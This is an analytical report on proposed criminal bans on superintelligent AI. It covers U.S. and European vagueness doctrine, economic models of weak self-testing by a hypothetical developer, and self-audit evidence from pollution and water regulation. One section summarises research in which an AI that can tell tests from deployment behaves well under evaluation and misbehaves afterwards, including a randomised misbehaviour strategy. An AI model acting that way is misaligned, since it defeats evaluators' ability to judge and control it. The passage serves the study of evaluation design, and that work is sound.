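The vagueness objection to a criminal law is that people cannot tell what it forbids or that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In the United States, the objection rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, and either fault is enough to invalidate a law. Justice Antonin Scalia restated the test in the Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The concern about enforcement is that a law without standards leaves police, judges and juries to make up the policy case by case.

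*Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982) shows how hard it can be to have a whole law struck down for vagueness in advance. The village, in Illinois, required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold pipes, rolling papers and roach clips (used for smoking cannabis), sued instead of applying for a licence. Because it challenged the entire ordinance before anyone enforced it, it had to show that the wording was too vague in every application. It lost in the U.S. Supreme Court because the wording plainly covered roach clips. A business whose own conduct is clearly illegal also cannot complain that the law would be unclear for somebody else.

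The same ruling made the strictness of the test depend on the kind of law. Courts allow economic regulation more vagueness because businesses plan ahead, read the relevant law and can often ask an agency what it means. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* explains that courts are stricter with criminal laws and laws that threaten constitutional rights, and more lenient where a law requires a guilty state of mind. A threshold offence has features of both economic regulation and criminal law. It regulates a few wealthy companies with good lawyers, but S. 5493 could send their managers to prison for 20 years. Developers might also claim a free-speech right to publish their models. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it is unsettled whether that protection extends to a trained model's weights.

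*Johnson* is the best precedent for developers. A federal statute set a 15-year minimum sentence for certain offenders caught with a gun if they had three earlier convictions for serious drug offences or violent felonies. Violent felonies included any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Under earlier rulings, judges had to ignore what the offender had done, imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate its danger. This left them unsure how to measure the risk and how much risk was enough, and the Court held that the two uncertainties together made the clause void. It had tried to interpret the clause in four cases since 2007 without finding a usable standard. Lower courts disagreed about results, as they do even under clear laws, but also about what they were supposed to measure.

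In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar clause in deportation law, which the government had used against a man with burglary convictions in California. Deportation is a civil matter, but a majority of the justices refused to relax the vagueness test for it.

The reach of this reasoning is debatable. The Court took care to protect the many laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. SCOTUSblog's *The Court strikes down the ACCA's residual clause as vague* (2015) raises the question of whether the real problem was the imaginary ordinary case. If it was, *Johnson* is less useful to Larkfield, because a jury would be considering one actual model. But the Court also rejected the argument that a law is valid just because some conduct clearly falls within it, which is hard to reconcile with *Hoffman Estates*. A prosecutor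 would cite *Hoffman Estates* against the maker of the world's most capable model, while a developer with a borderline model would cite *Johnson*.

### Legal certainty in Europe

European courts call the equivalent requirement legal certainty. Under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, people must be able to foresee, if necessary with legal advice, what will make them criminally liable.

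*Cantoni v. France* (1996) concerned a supermarket manager whom French courts had convicted of selling medicinal products that only pharmacists could sell. The products included vitamin C and antiseptic, and French judges had disagreed about whether some such products were medicines. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the law. It accepted that any category has grey areas, and held that a definition is good enough if it is clear in the large majority of cases. It also expected people in a trade to take special care over the risks of their work. It thought earlier French rulings should have warned the manager that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

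EU law has a similar rule. In the *Intertanko* case (2008), shipping organisations objected to a directive that penalised pollution caused by "serious negligence" without defining the term. The EU's Court of Justice found the term clear enough, because negligence was already an established concept in national legal systems and "serious" negligence meant a patent breach of a duty of care.

These rulings somewhat support a threshold offence, because AI developers are professionals who can pay for legal advice. But the advice in *Cantoni* would have drawn on years of French decisions about medicines, and the first developer to face a threshold offence would have no comparable decisions to consult.

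### Drugs with a "substantially similar" structure

The closest American comparison for a threshold defined in words comes from drug law. Chemists can change a few atoms in an illegal drug and sell the result before the government has listed it. Congress responded in 1986 with a law on "analogues", which treats a substance sold for human consumption like a listed drug if it meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug, and it must have a substantially similar or stronger effect, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The law does not give a number or a method for measuring similarity.

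Stephen McFadden sold stimulant powders known as bath salts, and in recorded phone calls he compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. He argued that he had not known they were analogues of controlled substances. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), decided eight days before *Johnson*, the Supreme Court held that the prosecution must prove he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. Prosecutors could show either that he knew the substance was illegal, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew its structure and effects, even if he did not know that the law treated it as an analogue. The Court sent the case back because the jury had not been given this instruction. It also rejected McFadden's claim that only a stricter requirement could save the law from vagueness, because requiring proof of knowledge already reduced that problem.

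If a court read a threshold offence in the same way, prosecutors could use emails in which Larkfield's managers acknowledged that releasing L4 was illegal. Without such emails, they could instead prove that the managers knew what L4 could do. If a manager knew that L4 had guided amateurs through most of a weapon design, it would be no defence that he did not consider this "significant" help.

Chemists have no agreed way to decide whether two molecules are substantially similar. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called alphaethyltryptamine, partly because the experts could not agree even on a method of comparing structures. But in *United States v. Roberts* (2004), a federal appeals court in New York reinstated charges over an industrial solvent, although experts had disagreed there too. The body converts that solvent into a listed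 drug, GHB, which gave the court firmer evidence than a comparison of structural diagrams. Most courts have upheld the law, so disagreement among experts does not by itself defeat a prosecution. Like the conversion to GHB, evidence that amateurs had completed a dangerous task with L4's help might persuade a court when a score on a set of questions would not.

### Rifles, kits and conversion

Gun law largely avoids the chemists' difficulty, because a rifle either fires several shots with one pull of the trigger or does not. Disputes are more often about what the owner knew and about weapons that could be converted to automatic fire.

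In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned Harold Staples's conviction for having an unregistered machine gun. It held that the prosecution had to prove he knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun, but not that he knew the law required him to register it. The federal definition of a machine gun includes any weapon that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire. Staples owned an AR-15, a civilian rifle that normally fires one shot at a time. Somebody had filed away a metal stop on it and fitted parts from the military version, and it fired automatically when government agents tested it. Staples testified that it had never fired automatically for him and had barely worked even one shot at a time. The Court reasoned that many Americans own guns lawfully, so owning one does not by itself give a person reason to think they may be committing a crime,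 and that up to ten years in prison was a harsh penalty for an innocent mistake. Jurors could still infer knowledge from visible signs, or from evidence that the owner had fired the gun automatically.

Larkfield could make much the same defence. L4 scored 54% in Larkfield's own tests, and a government laboratory with better scaffolding might get 66%. People use AI models lawfully every day, so owning one is no more suspicious than owning a rifle. The comparison is imperfect because Larkfield built L4, whereas Staples had a rifle that looked ordinary. A jury might reasonably expect a manufacturer to know more about its product than a customer does.

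The gun statute in *Staples* did not specify a mental element, so the Court presumed that Congress wanted one. Congress can choose a less demanding mental element if it does so clearly. Because recklessness is enough under S. 5493, the Sanders–Casar bill, a court would have little room to read in a requirement of knowledge.

*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concerned a 1968 statute that covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile. In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule that applied the statute to kits of parts and explained "readily" with a list of factors, including time, expertise, equipment and expense. Someone who had never seen one of these kits before built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the whole rule by seven votes to two, because at least some kits met the definition.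 It left less complete kits for later cases.

Nobody was on trial in that case, so the government did not have to prove what any seller knew, but it would have to in a prosecution. Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out in a separate opinion that dealing in firearms without a licence is a crime only if done wilfully, which would protect a seller who did not realise that selling the kits without a licence was unlawful.

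### Four phrases on trial

The early summary of S. 5493 by Sanders and Casar used the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance", but the bill as unveiled requires a system to exceed that performance, as Cappelletti reports. This matters because AI that equals human reasoning is what people usually call artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and superintelligence is supposed to go beyond it, as Roll Call explains. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the bill covered systems that only match human performance, prosecutors would quote him. He could answer that AGI has many definitions, but that would be awkward to explain to a jury.

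Neither wording specifies which humans the system is to be compared with. L4 might be better than most biology graduates at troubleshooting an experiment, worse than a leading virologist, and very poor at running a laboratory for a month. It is also unclear how many domains make up a "broad range". But a system that beat the best specialists in almost every field would be covered on any reading, so this phrase would probably survive a challenge to the whole law like Flipside's. A developer charged over a model with L4's mixed record would have a much stronger argument that the wording is too vague.

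Gun law has already tested something close to "can easily be modified to exhibit", another phrase from the sponsors' summary. A court could borrow the firearms agency's factors and consider how many days of further training L4 would need, and how much money and skill that would take. It would also have to decide who does the modifying. Larkfield can retrain L4 in an afternoon, but a customer who uses the model only through a website may not be able to retrain it at all. A more serious difficulty is that a jury cannot judge how easily Larkfield could modify L4 to match human performance across a broad range of tasks without first deciding what level of performance would qualify. This is less of a problem with a converted pistol, because it is usually clear whether the pistol works.

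The phrase "greatly accelerate" raises both of the uncertainties in *Johnson* again. The bill covers a model's capacity to speed up AI research, not the acceleration itself. The METR estimate that Reason cites, which used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, measured a company's progress, to which many models, engineers and computers contributed. A prosecutor would have to work out how much of that progress one model could produce, and then persuade the jury that this amount was great. Measuring the hours that engineers saved, or the cost of reaching a given result, could give a different answer. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement.

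"Could lead to" is the weakest of the four. Almost any advance in AI could lead to superintelligence by some route, and a court would have to forecast years of research to decide whether a particular one could. The judges in *Johnson* objected to much shorter chains of speculation, such as whether a burglar might meet the householder. But the bill lists six characteristics, and a court that wanted to uphold the bill could read the list as complete and treat "could lead to" as an explanation of why they were included. The prosecution would then have to prove only that L4 had one of the listed characteristics. If the six were only examples, a developer could hardly know what else the law forbade.

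### Too broad, or too vague?

Reason objected in November 2026 that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is not a strong legal argument. Possessing an unregistered machine gun is already a crime, even if nobody has ever fired it, and many people would want the law to intervene before a model helps to start an epidemic. Whether the danger from AI justifies similar treatment is a policy question.

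Reason's complaint that the bill would outlaw models already in use is about breadth, and it is hard to reconcile with a complaint about vagueness. If the wording plainly covers today's leading models, their developers have fair notice. The Court said in *Hoffman Estates* that if a state court read the village's ordinance as banning the sale of every kind of pipe, a seller of corncob pipes could argue that the village never intended to cover them, but he could not call the law vague.

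A broad definition can still lead to arbitrary enforcement. Most advanced models can deceive a person in some setting, so a ban on the capacity to deceive might make every large developer a potential defendant. Prosecutors would choose which to charge, perhaps by political sympathy. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court declined to strike down a law when the danger of arbitrary enforcement was still speculative. A developer that could show prosecutors had singled it out would have a better argument.

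Some lawyers who favour strict AI regulation worry instead about bans defined by an outcome. Campaigners may ask for a ban on AI that could cause human extinction, but legislators need a description that someone can check in advance to know which systems the ban covers. S. 5493 uses an outcome-based definition when it refers to systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No one can test for that directly, and a full demonstration would make prosecution impossible. Larkfield's in-house lawyers would be told to find a way round the phrase, and they could truthfully say that L4 had never done anything of the sort.

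Campaigners can reply that a slogan need not be as precise as a statute. The assault weapons ban that Congress passed in 1994 had a simple name, but the law itself listed specific models and features. It also limited magazines to ten rounds, and the limit covered magazines that someone could readily convert to hold more. However, the ban also shows that a precise definition can be poorly targeted. Many of the listed features had more to do with a military appearance than with how deadly a rifle was, and powerful hunting rifles remained legal. Similarly, a ban on AI models that score above 60% on a named test would give developers clear notice of what was prohibited but might miss the dangerous models.

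### When experts disagree about the measure

Supporters of a threshold offence can cite *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a criminal law may use technical terms that the people it governs know well enough to apply, even if others do not. But the builders in that case won. An Oklahoma law required them to pay workers the "current rate" of wages in the locality, and the Court found no single current rate and no clear boundary to the locality. "Uplift" in weapons design has a similar problem, since Amazon's two ways of measuring it gave different answers for the same model.

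*Johnson* suggests where courts should draw the distinction. A jury can resolve an ordinary dispute over whether L4 passed a test that the experts agree is the right one. But if each side's experts have a different test, the jury has to choose the law as well as the facts. Most disagreement about biological and chemical capability is still of the second kind, although the drug cases show that many judges will tolerate some of it.

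An agency could settle the matter by choosing a measure, even if experts disagree. Drivers know that a blood-alcohol level of 0.08% is over the limit, whatever scientists think of 0.07%. The Supreme Court allowed a similar arrangement for drugs in *Touby v. United States* (1991), where Congress had let the attorney general temporarily ban new substances, with criminal penalties for selling them. Since 2024, federal courts have decided for themselves what an unclear statute means, so Congress would be wise to expressly authorize the agency to define the threshold.

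An agency may have no existing measurement to adopt. Khan examined OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 for a federal law and found that it relies on measurements that do not yet exist for recursive self-improvement, loss of control and even weapons capability. The proposal would leave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models, to develop them later with the companies it measures. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which after four years still had no settled definition of the "critical" incidents it covers. She adds that an agency cannot rewrite binding rules at will, because it must consult the public and give reasons. By the time it had done so, new models might have made its test too easy. Legislators could at least avoid unfairness by providing that the offence takes effect only when the agency's rule does.

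The remaining argument, from *McFadden*, is that proof of knowledge makes up for vague wording. It works well when the disputed point is a fact the defendant knew, such as a test result, but badly when the dispute is about what the result means. Larkfield's managers may know that L4 scores 54% without tools and 66% with them, and still not know whether either figure amounts to "uplift", because nobody does. If knowing the scores is enough for guilt, requiring knowledge does not make the legal line any clearer to them. S. 5493 offers even less protection, since any developer of advanced models is aware of some risk that its next one will have a listed trait.

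Congress could instead require proof that the managers knew L4 was above the threshold. This would protect managers who honestly disagreed about the measure, but it would also protect any company with a letter from a respectable expert who preferred the lower figure. Under either version, a developer can also avoid ever seeing its model display the capability, just as Staples said he had never seen his rifle fire automatically. Subject to the rules on wilful blindness, a company that stops testing at 54% is less likely to be convicted under a knowledge requirement than one that continues to 66%.

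## Economic models of punishing what self-testing reveals

A company that looks hard for a danger may find one and then have to give up a product or risk a penalty, while a company that barely looks can keep the product and hope nothing goes wrong. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled this problem for firms that check their own employees, factories and products. Their models show which kinds of penalty give a developer like Larkfield a reason to test badly, but they cannot show how real companies behave.

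### The price of a thorough test

Suppose releasing L4 is worth 100 to Larkfield (in units of $10 million) and there is a 50% chance that L4 is over the capability threshold. If it is, a thorough test will detect this 90% of the time and a weak test 20% of the time. Neither test gives false alarms, and both cost the same to run. When Larkfield detects a crossing, it cancels the release and loses the 100. When it misses one, it releases the model and faces an expected punishment of pF, where p is the chance of conviction and F is the penalty.

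With a weak test, the chance that L4 is over the threshold and Larkfield finds out is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, which costs Larkfield 10 on average. The chance that L4 is over and Larkfield misses it is 40%, so weak testing costs 10 + 0.4pF in total. The same calculation for thorough testing gives 45 + 0.05pF. Weak testing is therefore cheaper whenever pF is below 100. If prosecutors win convictions in only 5% of cases, the penalty must exceed 2,000, or 20 times the value of the release, for thorough testing to be cheaper.

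The break-even point of 100 does not depend on how good the tests are or how likely L4 is to be dangerous. With each extra crossing it detects, Larkfield loses a release worth 100 but avoids an expected punishment of pF, so better testing benefits it only if pF exceeds 100. If pF is below 100, Larkfield would do best not to test at all, and it runs a weak test only because a law, a customer or its own safety framework requires one.

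The break-even point depends on what happens after a detection. If Larkfield could remove the dangerous ability at a cost of 30 and then release L4, pF would only have to exceed 30. A ban on possession raises the break-even point, because retraining L4 would not undo the crime.

Few fines are close to 20 times the value of a release. If L4's release is worth $1 billion, the penalty would have to be $20 billion, but California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. A fine also can't take more than the company owns. Even the "corporate death penalty" in S. 5493 costs shareholders only the value of the company, which may be less than 20 times the value of its main product.

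### Records that help the prosecutor

So far, Larkfield's chance of conviction has not depended on how it tests. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed companies whose chance of conviction depends on how they monitor their employees. In her model, a company is strictly liable for its employees' crimes, so it pays a fixed fine whenever the government detects one, whatever precautions it took. Monitoring deters some employees, but it also makes the government more likely to learn of the crimes that still occur, because prosecutors can subpoena the company's records and American companies have no right against self-incrimination.

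*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates the model with numbers. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each crime, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. A higher fine doesn't help, because it raises the expected fines in both cases by the same proportion.

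In a milder version, monitoring reduces the crimes to two and raises the probability of detection to one in three. The company expects to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of a whole one, so it has some reason to monitor. But if the fine is just high enough to make the company bear the full harm of each crime, monitoring saves the company only the harm of one crime, while it spares society the harm of three. Tripling the fine would correct this, but the company would then spend too much on other precautions and produce too little.

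Larkfield could face the same trap. A thorough test that narrowly fails to detect a crossing leaves evidence in the form of scores, emails and engineers who were worried. Suppose the chance of conviction for a missed crossing is 5% after a weak test and 20% after a thorough one. The penalty then has to exceed 3,500. If the chance after a thorough test is 40%, no penalty is high enough, because a missed crossing is eight times less likely than after a weak test but eight times more likely to lead to conviction. A knowledge requirement would widen the gap between the two chances of conviction.

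The comparison with employees is limited because testing L4 does not make it less capable, whereas monitoring can deter a dishonest salesman. Arlen and Kraakman also distinguish monitoring from preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder without making it easier to detect. Strict liability encourages preventive measures well because the company gains from every harm it avoids and creates no evidence against itself. Removing weapons research from L4's training data would be one such measure. A threshold offence could therefore lead developers to build safer models even while they tested less, which its supporters could fairly count in its favour.

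*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) comes closer to Larkfield's position, because the company in its model does not know what harm it is causing until it investigates. Investigating costs money but reveals the harm with certainty, and the company then decides whether to fix it. Investigating also makes the regulator more likely to find out. The paper gives the example of the brewer Coors, which reviewed its own plant in Colorado and found that spilled beer was producing illegal emissions. The state sought more than $1 million in fines over a problem it would not otherwise have known about.

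In a simple example, a problem causes harm of 30, and the regulator detects it 30% of the time if the company has investigated and 15% of the time if it has not. With a fine of 100, a company that knows about the problem expects to pay 30, so it has the right incentive to make any repair that costs less. But a company that has not looked expects to pay only 15. If the repair costs 20, finding and fixing the problem leaves the company 5 worse off than not looking, although society would gain 10. If the repair costs 40, it is not worth making, and investigating only doubles the expected fine. A negligence rule, which fines only companies that fail to make a worthwhile repair, removes the penalty for investigating in the second case, but in the first case the company still does better by not looking.

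Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution is a higher fine for companies that did not investigate, which in this example would be 200. Since a regulator may not be able to see whether a company investigated, they propose indirect signs of it, such as how the regulator detected the harm. In their example, revealing documents turn up in 70% of the cases against companies that investigated and 20% of the cases against those that did not. The regulator can reward investigation by charging one and a third times the harm when it finds such documents and eight times the harm when it does not. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its sums need one and a third.)

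Criminal law tends to do the opposite, because a document that proves knowledge helps to convict. Pfaff and Sanchirico's scheme also requires figures on how investigation changes the chance of detection. An environmental agency might collect these from thousands of factories, but nobody has prosecuted enough AI developers to estimate them.

### Silence and confession

A duty to publish test results can discourage testing even if bad results go unpunished. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that do not know how risky their products are but can pay to find out. In their model, buyers cannot tell whether a firm that discloses nothing is ignorant or hiding bad news.

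Suppose buyers would pay 120 for a product that its maker has shown to be safe, 80 for one shown to be risky and 100 if nobody knows. If the maker must publish its results, testing gives it an equal chance of getting 120 or 80, which averages 100, the same as it would get without testing. (In the full model, testing has some value because the maker can adjust its price to what it learns.) If the maker can withhold its results, buyers grow suspicious of silence and pay only 95 for a product without published results. A maker that tests then gets 120 after good news and 95 after bad, an average of 107.5, which is 12.5 more than it would get without testing.

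More firms therefore test when they can hide bad results. The public then learns of more good results and fewer bad ones, and Polinsky and Shavell show that society can be better off under either voluntary or mandatory disclosure. The same is true if firms are liable for negligence. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent, because buyers know they will receive compensation and so don't care about the risk. If the government could perfectly control how much firms test, mandatory disclosure would be better. In practice it controls only some aspects of testing. For example, American mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test for longer or check whether the smoke is poisonous.

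This model probably understates the problem for dangerous AI because it assumes that the 
victims are the buyers, who pay less for a risky product and so give the maker some reason to learn about the risk. Most victims of a biological attack would have no dealings with Larkfield, and no company could compensate them all.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) offers a more hopeful result. In its model, offenders can report themselves and accept a sure penalty instead of risking an uncertain one. Someone with a 5% chance of losing 2,000 has an expected loss of 100, and should prefer to confess and pay 99. The law deters almost as well as before, the government saves the cost of finding those who confess, and offenders bear less risk.

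As Pfaff and Sanchirico point out, however, the offenders in that model already know what they did. If Larkfield's weak test missed a threshold crossing, Larkfield wouldn't know it had anything to confess. The regulator would still have to inspect companies that stay silent because they never looked, and a company might report a minor problem to draw attention away from a worse one.

### Changing the example

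The table shows how changing one assumption of the Larkfield example at a time affects the penalty above which thorough testing is worthwhile. The chance of conviction is 5% unless otherwise noted.

| Change | Penalty needed (release = 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| Court excuses every miss after a thorough test | 1,750 |
| Court also excuses half of the misses after a weak test | 3,500 |
| Weak testing is the only offence | 700 |
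| Outsider tests before release and detects 90% of crossings | 2,000 |
| Outsider tests after release, raising the chance of conviction to 50% | 200 |
| Thorough testing brings 14 in publicity | 1,200 |
| Each missed crossing brings an expected loss of 50 from disaster | 1,000 |

An excuse for good-faith testing helps little, because thorough tests seldom miss and developers would seldom need it. The excuse does harm if courts cannot tell good testing from bad, and a skilled lawyer could present many weak tests as reasonable. If courts excused every miss, weak testing would cost 10 and thorough testing 45, whatever the penalty. Experience with pollution suggests similar caution. Guerrero and Innes found that limited immunity for self-audits tended to reduce toxic emissions in American states, while sweeping immunity raised them.

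Punishing weak testing itself is much more effective. An expected punishment of 35 is enough, because Larkfield faces it every time it tests weakly, not only when L4 is over the threshold and the test misses this. The chance of conviction should also be higher, since the prosecutor need not prove what L4 can do. If that chance is 50%, a penalty of 70 would be enough, which is less than the release is worth. However, a competent test is hard to define. Arlen and Kraakman warn that an uncertain standard can lead companies to monitor too much or too little, but they think even a poorly drawn duty is better than strict liability, which may produce no monitoring.

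An outside tester changes the outcome more than it changes Larkfield's incentive. If an outsider who detects 90% of crossings also tests L4 before release, and misses different things than Larkfield does, the chance of releasing a model over the threshold after a weak test falls from 40% to 4%. The penalty needed to make Larkfield test thoroughly remains 2,000, but without any penalty Larkfield gains 3.5 from weak testing instead of 35. The outside test helps less if both testers lack the same skill. Testing after release instead raises the chance of conviction, but customers already have the model by then.

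Some developers want a high score because the same test may measure both a model's commercial value and its danger. A model that finds software flaws, for example, impresses customers who want to repair them. If thorough testing brought in 35 or more in sales or investment, Larkfield would do it without any threat of punishment. This incentive is weaker in biology, where Larkfield could advertise L4's skill at ordinary laboratory work and leave its knowledge of weapons largely unexamined.

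Customers may also pay for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model. Competition among those firms generally increases the provider's spending on safety. Audits and fines increase it further but reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI. Here too, most of the benefit comes from harms that customers notice and pay for.

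Fear of a disaster works like the threat of punishment, because both add to the cost of a missed crossing. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost Larkfield 5,000 equals an expected punishment of 50. But Larkfield can lose no more than it owns, and the harm to others could be far larger.

The figure of 20 times the release is therefore fragile, but two results are more robust. First, a penalty for missed crossings gives a developer little reason to test well unless the penalty outweighs the cost of detecting a crossing. Second, at the same chance of conviction, a penalty for weak testing can be smaller than a penalty for a crossing that the testing misses.

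### When the model has a strategy

The older economic models treat what is being tested as passive. By contrast, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game between an evaluator and an AI that may have aims of its own. The evaluator tests one copy of the AI and deploys another if the first behaves well. The AI scores 1 if it takes its preferred action after deployment and 0 if the evaluator does not deploy it. The evaluator gains or loses 1 depending on what the deployed AI does.

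Suppose an AI prefers to misbehave and can tell a test from real use. It behaves well in the test, misbehaves once deployed, and always succeeds. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to follow the same strategy in both, and its best strategy is to misbehave at random half the time. It then passes half the tests and misbehaves in half of the deployments that follow, so it succeeds one time in four and the evaluator breaks even.

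Evaluation awareness would make a thorough test by Larkfield less accurate than it appears. If the test detected only 50% of crossings instead of 90%, Larkfield's expected punishment after honest, careful testing would rise from 0.05pF to 0.25pF, because its punishment would depend on L4's strategy as well as its own.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) studies a designer who evaluates an AI and then decides what it may do. If more capable models are also less biased, the designer can do as well as if she already knew the AI's capability and alignment. That result does not apply to the case that most worries supporters of threshold offences, in which more capable models have worse aims.

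Other models of AI regulation concern who has to act, and when. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a case in which one company creates a general-purpose AI and specialists adapt it. It finds that a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, 2024) shows how delays in testing can harm AI policy. In the Larkfield example, one test before release is enough, but a real developer may have to test again whenever customers find new tools for the model.

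### The people who decide

Arlen and Kraakman assume that a company's enforcement policy maximises its profits, and the Larkfield example uses the same simplification. But managers decide how to test, and they do not share all of the company's gains or losses. Suppose a manager would personally gain $1 million from L4's release and faces a 5% chance of prison if it is over the threshold. By the same arithmetic as before, prison would have to be worse for her than losing $20 million to deter her. Many people would think 20 years in prison much worse than that, so a prison sentence could deter her where no realistic fine would. This is probably the best economic argument for making the offence criminal.

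The argument is weaker if the chance of conviction is very low. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that a likely small penalty deters people more than an unlikely large one, even when the expected penalty is the same. Newer work by Jennifer Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser, described in ProMarket, examines how to balance company liability with individual liability and suggests that neither can fully replace the other.

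These economic models also leave out professional norms, which may lead AI testers to refuse to test badly. If Larkfield's biology team would resign rather than run the weak test, and replacing the team would cost more than 35, Larkfield would test thoroughly even if no law required it.

Whistleblowers raise the chance of conviction. If ten people know that a manager forbade better tools, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. American law offers rewards for information about insider trading and fraud against the government, and a similar reward could make reporting more likely. But if nobody at Larkfield has tried L4 with better tools, employees can report only that the testing was weak, not that the model is over the threshold.

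## Evidence from other industries that test themselves

Factories, water suppliers and carmakers have long had to measure their own performance against a legal limit or pay someone else to do it. Their records show how real companies behave when a bad result would cost them money, whereas the economic models rest on assumptions about this behaviour. Most of the penalties were administrative, such as fines and closure orders, but scandals at Volkswagen and Boeing also led to criminal trials.

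### Who pays the tester

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its more polluting factories have had to commission a yearly audit from a certified firm, which visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The regulator can strike off a dishonest auditor, which is a severe penalty on paper. But factories were paying about $480 for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

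*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that the researchers ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around the state's two largest cities, and 240 of them kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers chose an auditor at random and paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched these checks, from $700 for the least accurate quarter to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

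Near the end of the trial, the researchers sent the same checkers to some of the factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the limit for airborne particles, with 73% of readings in a narrow band just below it. The checkers found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this by about 80%, although a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution under the new one, where they had no client to please, so the trial changed how auditors behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones.

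About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For a common measure of organic waste in water, that difference would be roughly 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

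Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Supporters of a threshold offence can fairly cite the trial as evidence that companies respond when a regulator has accurate information and uses its powers. But the factories responded to the punishment they could expect, which was mild for those just over the limit.

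The trial tested the whole package of changes, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have had much effect, since auditors could have kept the money and carried on as before. Audits do not always improve behaviour. *Don't look now* (2026), a paper on American funding for replacing lead pipes, cites a field experiment in Mexico that compared municipalities that had a federal auditor, a state auditor or neither. The audits did not increase compliance with a grant programme's rules.

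### How many samples to take

Whereas the auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, American water suppliers found a way to improve their results with genuine ones. Until 2016, federal rules limited the share of a supplier's samples that could contain coliforms, a group of bacteria that can indicate contamination. Under the old rule, as reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024), a supplier taking at least 40 samples a month complied if no more than 5% were positive. A supplier with three positives in 40 samples, or 7.5%, was in violation. If it took 20 more samples and all were clean, the rate fell to 5% and the violation disappeared, though the water was no safer.

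In *Sampling out*, Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) used monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003 to test whether suppliers took extra samples to avoid violations. The systems that stood to avoid a violation by taking extra samples were the most likely to take them. The researchers estimate that a significant number of additional violations would have occurred if suppliers had taken only the required number of samples.

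This was an observational study, so it cannot rule out innocent motives. A conscientious manager who gets a positive result may want more data. But the timing of the extra samples is suggestive. *Beyond Violations* (Poli, Couleau and colleagues, 2026) found that the American over-sampling was concentrated in months when a supplier had already detected contamination. It also found that about 45% of reporting municipalities in Brazil take more samples than they must, and that these report fewer violations than municipalities that take exactly the required number. But Brazil requires new samples after any positive result, and larger suppliers may have better water. The paper concludes that the official records cannot separate these explanations.

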